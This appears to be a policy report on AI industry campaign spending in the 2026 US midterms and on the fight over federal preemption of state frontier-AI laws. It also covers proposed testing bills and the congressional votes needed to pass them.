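Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is the largest political committee favoring lighter AI regulation. It supports a single national framework for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had each given it $25 million by June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave another $25 million. He dropped plans to give the same amount again because many OpenAI employees objected strongly.

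The group works through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It also has an allied nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that the nonprofit planned a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state ones.

Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show $50.8 million for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger number probably includes pledges and money for the nonprofit. Announcing a large sum helps the group even if it never spends the money, since part of the purpose is to make candidates hesitate to oppose it.

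Public First, founded by Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads ARI, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, is on the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. A spokesman said the money was for educating the public and not for political purposes, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later attributed half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised to Anthropic, which would be $40 million. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors either, so outsiders can't use its records to confirm how much Anthropic gave.

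Meta set up its own committees, mostly for state races. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" to candidates across the country. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees as of 22 June. Google and Meta also back a committee for California's legislative races. This money would affect a federal testing law only indirectly, if at all, through the state laws that Congress might override.

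Groups that want stricter AI rules outspent the industry's supporters in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favors stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, while the industry's Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Politico's figures, cited in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), are lower, at $44.4 million for groups that favor regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's supporters. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent far more than either network, at $166 million.

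### Alex Bores and the other races

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who used to work at Palantir, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. When he entered the Democratic primary, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and a committee started by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, added $3.3 million.

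Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and whom the industry had mostly left alone. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores, but the winner shared his position. Bores's side spent about twice as much as his opponents and still lost, which is evidence against the idea that money decides elections. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, the attacks seem mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. He might have lost by more without them.

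The table lists some of the other races. Its sources are NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*; UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*; and Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

| Candidate | AI money in support | Result |
|---|---|---|
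| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from two committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost the general election |
| Scott Wiener (D), California | $3 million from Public First to a committee backing him | Elected |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina | More than $1.6 million from a Public First committee | Won the primary |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois | More than $1 million from Leading the Future | Won the primary |
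| Aaron Flint (R), Montana, and Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina | More than $500,000 between them from American Mission | Both lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida | More than $300,000 from Leading the Future | Kept his seat |

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These rates are weak evidence of either group's power, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and both networks mostly stayed out of the close contests in November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The main exception was Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

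Winning candidates don't always vote as their backers hope. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, now talks about "federal guardrails". In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Governor-elect Byron Donalds, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Both networks supported House Republicans who are writing frontier AI bills. Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, calling him one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Two days later he and Trahan released the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act and its compulsory audits. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Each group probably chose someone whose views it already liked, which is much easier than using money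 to change a legislator's mind.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative". It didn't mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In Illinois, advertisements praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, according to Political Bytes (2026), a news summary. By contrast, one advertisement against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

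Leaving AI out makes sense for a group whose cause is unpopular. But a candidate who wins this way has promised voters nothing about testing, so neither side can claim a mandate from the result. Molly White, a researcher who follows the industry's political spending, told NPR that the main audience was other politicians, who would see what happened to a candidate on the wrong side.

Many candidates talked about the industry, usually to attack it. Democrats ran 659 advertisements about data centers in this cycle and none between 2020 and 2024, according to Politico figures cited by ynet. Most were about local construction and electricity bills, which are easier to explain in 30 seconds than frontier model testing.

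### How the RAISE Act changed

In November 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, Leading the Future attacked it as a threat to American progress. Hochul then pressed lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, and they agreed, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future came to support the final law but continued to oppose Bores, who had wanted the stricter version.

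The changes are consistent with successful lobbying but don't prove it. CNBC reported that Hochul asked for them, but not who or what persuaded her. She may simply have wanted New York and California to have similar rules. Still, the case suggests how industry pressure could weaken a federal bill without stopping it. A testing law might pass with smaller fines, longer deadlines and fewer incidents to report, and the companies could then endorse it.

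Issue One makes a stronger accusation about a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. It alleges that during Senate talks, Meta tried to insert complete legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. The allegation comes from an advocacy group and describes only an attempt, but it illustrates why drafting advice matters more than its cost would suggest, because one clause can be worth more to a company than years of campaign donations.

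### Whether lobbying blocks a testing law

Money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said, according to Infobae, that all of it was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in every quarter of 2026 reported so far, while asking for compulsory tests, and the pro-regulation super PACs outspent their rivals. OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act while its president was the best-known donor to a group that opposes stricter rules.

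There is good evidence that AI companies have access to policymakers. Six of them paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about one for every 1.6 members of Congress. Zuckerberg, Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sit on a White House advisory council on AI. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the venture firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations increase access in a field experiment published in 2016. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the offices learned that the attendees were donors. The experiment did not measure how anyone voted afterward.

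Companies lobby more when the government threatens them, so a rise in spending before a bill fails doesn't show that lobbying stopped it. Anthropic's lobbying spending reached a record in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, and OpenAI's did in the quarter of the Hugging Face breach. The threat of a bill may likewise have caused the lobbying, and something else may have stopped the bill. For the testing bills, other possible causes include the disagreement over testers that probably stalled the Senate talks, and most bills fail even when nobody lobbies against them.

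*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known study of the question, supports this caution. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years, and on most of them policy didn't change. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, partly because rich and poor groups tended to join the same coalitions. That is also true of AI, where OpenAI and Public Knowledge have both praised the FRONTIER Act. The study predates super PACs, so it may understate what campaign money can do now.

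The advantage it found was in defending the status quo, which fits the industry's recent record. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. In that case companies were asking Congress for something new. They can also lose when resisting change, as in 2026, when Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after a trade association asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Their position on compulsory testing is easier, because opponents win if Congress does nothing. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, made a similar point after the election, noting that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

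The crypto industry is a counterexample, since it wanted a new law and got one. Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But few voters cared about stablecoins. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions the public ignores, but does much worse once the public pays attention. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks the public is already paying attention to AI, and that members of Congress now fear voters more than the industry's money.

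He is probably right about a vote on whether to regulate AI at all. But the computing threshold for a frontier model, the independence rules for private verifiers and the deadline for a federal review get far less attention. The companies know more about these provisions than almost anyone in Congress, and lobbyists are more likely to change them than to defeat a bill.

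## State laws and preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. Developers would rather follow one national rule than a different one in each state, so they want federal law to override state laws, which is called preemption. Many legislators in both parties would agree to preemption only if federal law also imposed binding duties on the companies. Testing and preemption therefore tend to end up in the same bill, and disagreement over either can block the whole bill.

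Obernolte and Trahan's partnership began as a trade of this kind. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to preempt state AI laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability worried her. In exchange for a broad freeze on state laws, Obernolte accepted audits and reporting rules for developers. Bullock describes the June draft as a true bipartisan compromise that everyone hated.

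The September talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune followed the same pattern. Stan reports that their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. H.R. 9363, the bill to make CAISI permanent, requires nothing of developers and leaves out the freeze on state laws, which is probably one reason it passed committee 29–0.

### How a federal law displaces a state law

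Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also include a clause that lists what states may not do, which is called express preemption. If a federal law has no such clause, a court can still find conflict preemption, either because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law gets in the way of what Congress meant to achieve.

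Companies can seldom show that it is impossible to obey both a federal and a state law. If a federal law required an incident report within 72 hours and a state required one within 24, a company could satisfy both by reporting within 24. Judges have more discretion in deciding whether a state law obstructs what Congress intended. Suppose Congress gave the NSA 30 days to review each new model, and a state then added a 90-day test. A company could comply with both but might argue that Congress meant 30 days to be the longest wait, and a court could agree.

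An express preemption clause can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, and California's is normally 15 days. If Congress made 72 hours a floor, the federal deadline would override California's slower one, but another state could still require a report within 24 hours. If Congress made it a ceiling, no state could require faster reporting.

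### What the state frontier laws require

The New York and Illinois laws borrow heavily from California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three laws as substantially identical.

| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Since 1 January 2026 |
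| New York, RAISE Act | Similar transparency duties; incident reports within 72 hours; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar transparency duties, plus a yearly audit by an outside firm | Audits from 2028 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws makes a developer submit a model to government testers before release.

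The transparency rules are also easy to satisfy. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and California cannot realistically make the company write a better one. New York's financial regulator can issue rules under the RAISE Act, so it might demand more, but Bullock doubts that a state financial agency could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

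Illinois went further than the other two by requiring audits. Its law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards work well for company accounts because accountants have spent a century agreeing on them, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. The developer pays the auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Developers would also pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, but the verifiers would need a federal license.

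California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, relies on incentives instead of duties. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage its model caused. Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, backed the idea, and the IVOs in the House bills clearly resemble it. A voluntary scheme like this, however, attracts the developers who expect to pass.

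### Attempts to stop the states without replacing their laws

The first serious federal attempt to preempt state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a large budget bill. To fit Senate budget rules, senators tied it to federal broadband money. Obernolte supported the moratorium, which Bullock says would have overridden every state law aimed at AI and put essentially nothing in its place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Senator Blackburn's amendment to remove it, with only Thom Tillis voting against.

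Such a lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, because senators who see they will lose often vote with the winners. But it did show that Republicans would not unite behind a freeze with no federal standard attached.

By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked at adding the language to the annual defense bill. In early December he conceded that the bill wasn't the right place for it, and Congress passed the bill without it.

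President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose the federal broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order repeals nothing. Its effect depends on whether judges accept the task force's arguments and on how badly a state wants the money.

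On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection" the same day. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed it. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which existing federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. This theory would help the administration's lawsuits, but it has an obvious weakness because Congress hasn't created a regulatory scheme for AI that state laws could conflict with.

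Legal threats can still influence a state legislature. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a version that EPIC said dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it and legislators had already postponed it.

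The White House also intervened in Utah, over a bill much more closely related to frontier testing. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required child protection plans from developers with popular chatbots that children might use. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it impossible to fix, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

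HB 286 died in the Utah Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, writes that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. This may describe the same event, since sponsors often withdraw bills that can't pass. In June, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but his opposition to the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most of them against him.

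### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

Senator Blackburn, who led the vote against the moratorium, has herself proposed a bill that would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Large developers would have to write protocols for managing those risks, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers of advanced systems would also have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program and could not deploy a system until they had complied, much as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Of the current proposals, Blackburn's most clearly trades preemption for compulsory federal testing. The bill is unlikely to pass in full because it also covers copyright, children's safety, chip exports and housing for veterans.

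The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered less testing and restricted the states more. It would have stopped them for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Rep. Lori Trahan's office maintained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the best state rules on transparency and audits into national standards. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the same document described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized". It acknowledged that California would also lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. The draft did not include a federal replacement for every rule it might displace.

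Nobody could establish how much else the clause would cover. Bullock noted that no earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts had no precedent to follow. He would have accepted preemption of state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incidents if a strong federal version replaced each one. He thought most of the AI safety groups opposing the draft would then have dropped their objections.

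On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state measures. This fear was reasonable even if the sponsors meant the clause to be narrow, because a company facing an expensive state rule has every reason to argue that a vague phrase blocks it. The draft's duties on developers would also have expired after three years, as DLA Piper pointed out, so Congress would have had to renegotiate the whole exchange in 2029.

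Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under section 9, no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and decide which systems their own agencies buy. This comes close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock wanted. But although states would give up less than under the June draft, the preemption has no end date.

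The meaning of "new" could be disputed. A company would argue that it covers any duty beyond the federal ones, including those already in force. California could answer that SB 53 was already law when Congress acted. In the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which supports the company's reading. Judges disagree about how much weight to give such summaries, so a short amendment defining "new" would be safer than leaving the question to the courts.

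Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish a federal safety framework. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement months before the federal one began.

A laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue would not be subject to the FRONTIER Act's outside audits, and section 9 would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements.

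The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the developers' reports and sue for the federal penalties. California could not write a better rule of its own, but it could sue a company that broke the federal rules even if the Justice Department did not.

After the election Trahan reversed the clause's main feature. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, also wants a floor and would reject a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. The change is probably one reason Obernolte hasn't signed on. He entered the talks to get preemption, and a floor would leave in place the strictest state laws, which worry companies most.

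### One state law under each federal text

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing one, a developer must give an independent laboratory access to test it for catastrophic risks and wait for the laboratory's approval. Whether the law survives depends on what Congress has done.

| Federal position | Does the state law survive? | What federal law would require instead |
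|---|---|---|
| No federal statute | Yes, unless a court strikes it down on other grounds | Nothing |
| The 2025 moratorium, as the House passed it | No, for ten years | Nothing |
| A statute based on the White House's March 2026 framework | Probably not | A light national standard, not yet drafted |
| Blackburn's bill | No | Energy Department evaluation before deployment |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, for three years | Private audits of large developers' safety plans |
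| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | No, with no end date | Private verification for the largest developers, with no required test of each model before release |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | Probably not, though no text is public | A duty of care, with a government power to block releases |
| Trahan's November outline | Probably yes | The federal minimum, which the state law would exceed |
| H.R. 9363 (permanent CAISI) | Yes | Nothing, because testing stays voluntary |

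Even without a federal statute, the Justice Department's task force could sue. It might argue that the law burdens trade between states, since a developer in California would have to delay a product because of a New York rule. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were outside California. Executive Order 14409, the president's voluntary testing scheme, wouldn't displace the state law, because a company can volunteer a model to the NSA and also have a private laboratory test it.

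Under the June draft, the developer would win because the draft defines "development" to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds, if the developer performs or directs the work. A developer that hires a laboratory to do the evaluation is directing the work. The state could enforce its law again when the freeze expired.

The FRONTIER Act rules out the same law more directly. Its second area covers any requirement to give evaluators access to a model, and any requirement related to catastrophic risk that makes a model's release conditional on outside approval.

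A state would still have ways around section 9. It could refuse to buy untested models for its own agencies, because the bill protects state purchasing rules. It could try to forbid hospitals and banks from using untested models, but developers would object that such a ban forces them to test anyway, and the bill bars rules for users from imposing obligations on developers. It could also rely on ordinary negligence law, under which a developer that skipped a sensible test would have to defend that decision to a jury after an accident. Only the purchasing rule looks safe from challenge, and it would matter most in a large state such as California.

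Trahan's outline would preserve the state law as long as judges could tell which of two laws protects people better. That is easy here, because a test before release adds a safeguard to whatever is in the bill. It would be harder if the state tested models only for help with biological weapons but exempted their developers from federal-style audits. The outline doesn't settle who would compare the laws, or whether they would do so as a whole or provision by provision.

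### The case for one national rule, and the case against it

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Schruers argues that companies can't easily keep up with definitions and duties that differ from state to state, and that smaller firms may leave a state instead of complying. His example is online safety laws that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a forecast that depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

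These points have little to do with frontier testing. Most of the 131 laws concern other uses of AI, and a small business won't train a model with 10^26 operations. The three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can publish one safety framework for all three states.

The argument for a federal ceiling, which would stop states from adding their own requirements, is stronger for testing in particular. A developer can publish a safety framework in 50 states with little extra work, but a test takes time, skilled people and access to the model, sometimes with the safeguards removed. If five states each required a test by their own approved laboratory, a developer might have to give five organizations access to a model that can write working attack code, and thieves could target any of them. State laboratories would also compete for the same few experts that CAISI can't afford to hire.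 And some of the most important questions, such as those about nerve agents, have classified answers that state testers may not be allowed to see.

In a related argument, Bullock says that only the national government has the staff, legal experience and authority to run such a complicated technical program, and that it needs to start building the capacity now. But a federal floor would also build that capacity, so his argument supports a federal testing office without requiring Congress to block stricter state requirements.

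Fiefia defends the states' role by arguing that they acted because Congress didn't, and he calls them "laboratories of democracy." Some of the transparency provisions in the House sponsors' June draft came almost word for word from California's SB 53. If Congress had imposed the moratorium in 2025, its members would have had fewer working examples to draw on a year later.

Letting states regulate also protects against a federal law becoming outdated or going unenforced. Under section 9, if private verifiers didn't know how to assess the dangerous capabilities of 2029, California would have to wait for the federal government to act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia told a panel on 1 December. He was criticizing the three-year freeze in the June draft, which the FRONTIER Act dropped, but the objection applies even more to permanent preemption. The Commerce Department would write the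 federal rules, and its secretary has been skeptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock.

The two sides are closer on testing than on AI in general. At the same panel, Fiefia, one of the best-known Republican opponents of preemption, said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His proposal is nearly the same as the division in section 9. Schruers said "preemption for its own sake" wasn't the objective and that he wanted a harmonized national approach. Butler, from EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption.

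Butler's suggestion could work as a compromise. If the federal rule were as strict as the strictest state law, barring states from going further would not weaken any state's protections at first. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, set a similar condition when he asked that a national standard "protect at least as much as it preempts". That condition would be easy to meet now, because no state requires a government test before release, and a federal law that did would be stricter than all of them. States would still want to know who would update it.

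### Whether state laws make a federal statute more likely

State laws give companies a reason to want a federal one, even if it imposes audits. A developer facing New York's requirements in January 2027 and Illinois's audits a year later might accept federal audits to get a single set of rules. On 9 November Lieu asked the industry whether it would rather be regulated by Washington or by 50 separate states. More states are likely to pass such laws. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

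Current state laws are easy to obey, so they still put only mild pressure on AI companies. Large companies can comply by publishing a framework and filing incident reports. If a large state required an outside test before release, the pressure would rise immediately, since a developer could hardly withhold a model from a state like California. Such a requirement might do more to bring companies back to negotiations over a federal law than a dozen more transparency laws would.

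But state laws also make it easier to turn down a federal deal. A Democrat who dislikes the FRONTIER Act can vote no and still have SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Without those laws, a weak federal bill would look better to her because the alternative would be nothing. The stronger the state laws become, the more a federal ceiling has to offer in return. A federal floor would require companies to obey the new federal rules and any stricter state ones, so the companies that most want preemption might prefer no bill. Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and some of those Republicans will listen to the companies.

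Strong state laws probably make compulsory federal testing or audits more likely over several years, because they keep the industry interested in a national law, but less likely in the next few months, because they let both parties hold out for a better one. They should matter much less to a bill that only makes CAISI permanent, since it can pass without mentioning the states. That would change if House leaders recombined the parts of the June draft for a single vote, as Obernolte suggested in September. The CAISI provisions would then depend on an agreement over preemption that neither chamber has reached.

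## How a testing bill would pass Congress

H.R. 9363, the bill to make CAISI permanent, has cleared one committee, which is further than any other testing bill has gone in this Congress. It still needs House floor time, the Senate's agreement and the president's signature, all by 3 January 2027. Bills that would make testing compulsory must go through the same steps and have more opponents.

### Where a bill can stop

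The Speaker sends each new House bill to the committees that cover its subjects. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the lead, and the Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Each considers only the provisions in its own field. The Speaker can set the second committee a deadline, or its chair can agree to waive its review, so a double referral doesn't have to stop a bill. But it lets a second chair demand changes. The American AI Security Act, which would have the NSA review models, has to get through the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

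A committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup on a bill, and most bills never get one. If 218 House members sign a petition, they can force a bill out of committee, but only after the bill has been there for 30 legislative days, which is too slow for a bill that needs to pass this month.

The majority party's leaders then decide which bills reach the House floor. They can bring up a bill that faces little opposition under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. H.R. 9363 could probably pass this way, since the committee approved it unanimously. A disputed bill normally needs only a simple majority, but the Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, must first set the terms of debate. Mike Johnson, who is Speaker until January, thinks AI companies can regulate themselves.

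In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, a step called cloture. Supporters may need those 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and again to finish it, and each round can take several days. Even the annual defense bill failed the first of these votes, 50 to 46, on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the bill's cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran.

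Both chambers also have to pass identical text. If the House passed a bill that relies on private verifiers and the Senate passed one that relies on NIST, neither would become law until negotiators agreed on who runs the tests.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law as long as Congress is still in session. If Congress has adjourned for good, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. A testing bill that reached Trump after about 22 December could therefore fail because he didn't sign it.

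Every bill that hasn't passed both chambers dies when this Congress ends on 3 January. Its sponsors can introduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and a new referral, and the committee has to vote again. That might delay H.R. 9363 by only a few weeks. Starting over would set the FRONTIER Act back less, since neither of its committees seems to have taken it up.

Congress can still move quickly when a bill has enough support. Senators introduced a large energy-permitting bill in September, and the Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that the House cleared it 249–176 on 1 December and that Trump was expected to sign it. The White House wanted that bill, and no compulsory testing bill has similar backing.

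### The votes in the next Congress

In January, Democrats will have 56 senators, including the independents who caucus with them, and Republicans will have 44. In the House, Democrats will have at least 259 members and Republicans at least 173, according to Lau and colleagues. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats vote together.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
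|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate after cloture | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Cloture, the vote to end Senate debate on a bill, takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a vote against. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members who vote, so absences lower the number needed.

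Democrats won't always vote together. On the permitting bill, 46 House Democrats voted yes even though some of their leaders opposed it. If 20 House Democrats voted against a testing bill, some perhaps because they found it too weak, overriding a veto would take 51 Republican votes instead of 31.

Four Republican senators seem open to some kind of bill. Josh Hawley has his own compulsory testing bill, and Todd Young has cosponsored the one that would make CAISI permanent. Ted Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, also counts John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have pushed for action on AI. But the four want different things. Young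 has backed voluntary testing, so he might not vote for a bill that made tests compulsory to win Hawley's support. Cruz's September draft would have overridden state laws, which many Democrats would refuse to do.

If the president opposes the bill, the filibuster hardly matters, because supporters would need 67 senators to override a veto. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority and still be 11 votes short of an override. They would need a quarter of Republican senators to join them, compared with 31 House Republicans, or fewer than one in five. An override is therefore probably harder in the Senate, assuming Republicans in both chambers are about equally willing to defy Trump.

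Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but that a strong one would struggle to get 67. He expects some measures to do better, perhaps getting as many as 90, and his best example is a requirement that companies protect their models' weights from Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and shutdown powers. He doesn't list compulsory testing among these measures. He wants much stricter regulation, which makes his doubts that it could get a supermajority somewhat more credible.

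### Unanimous consent

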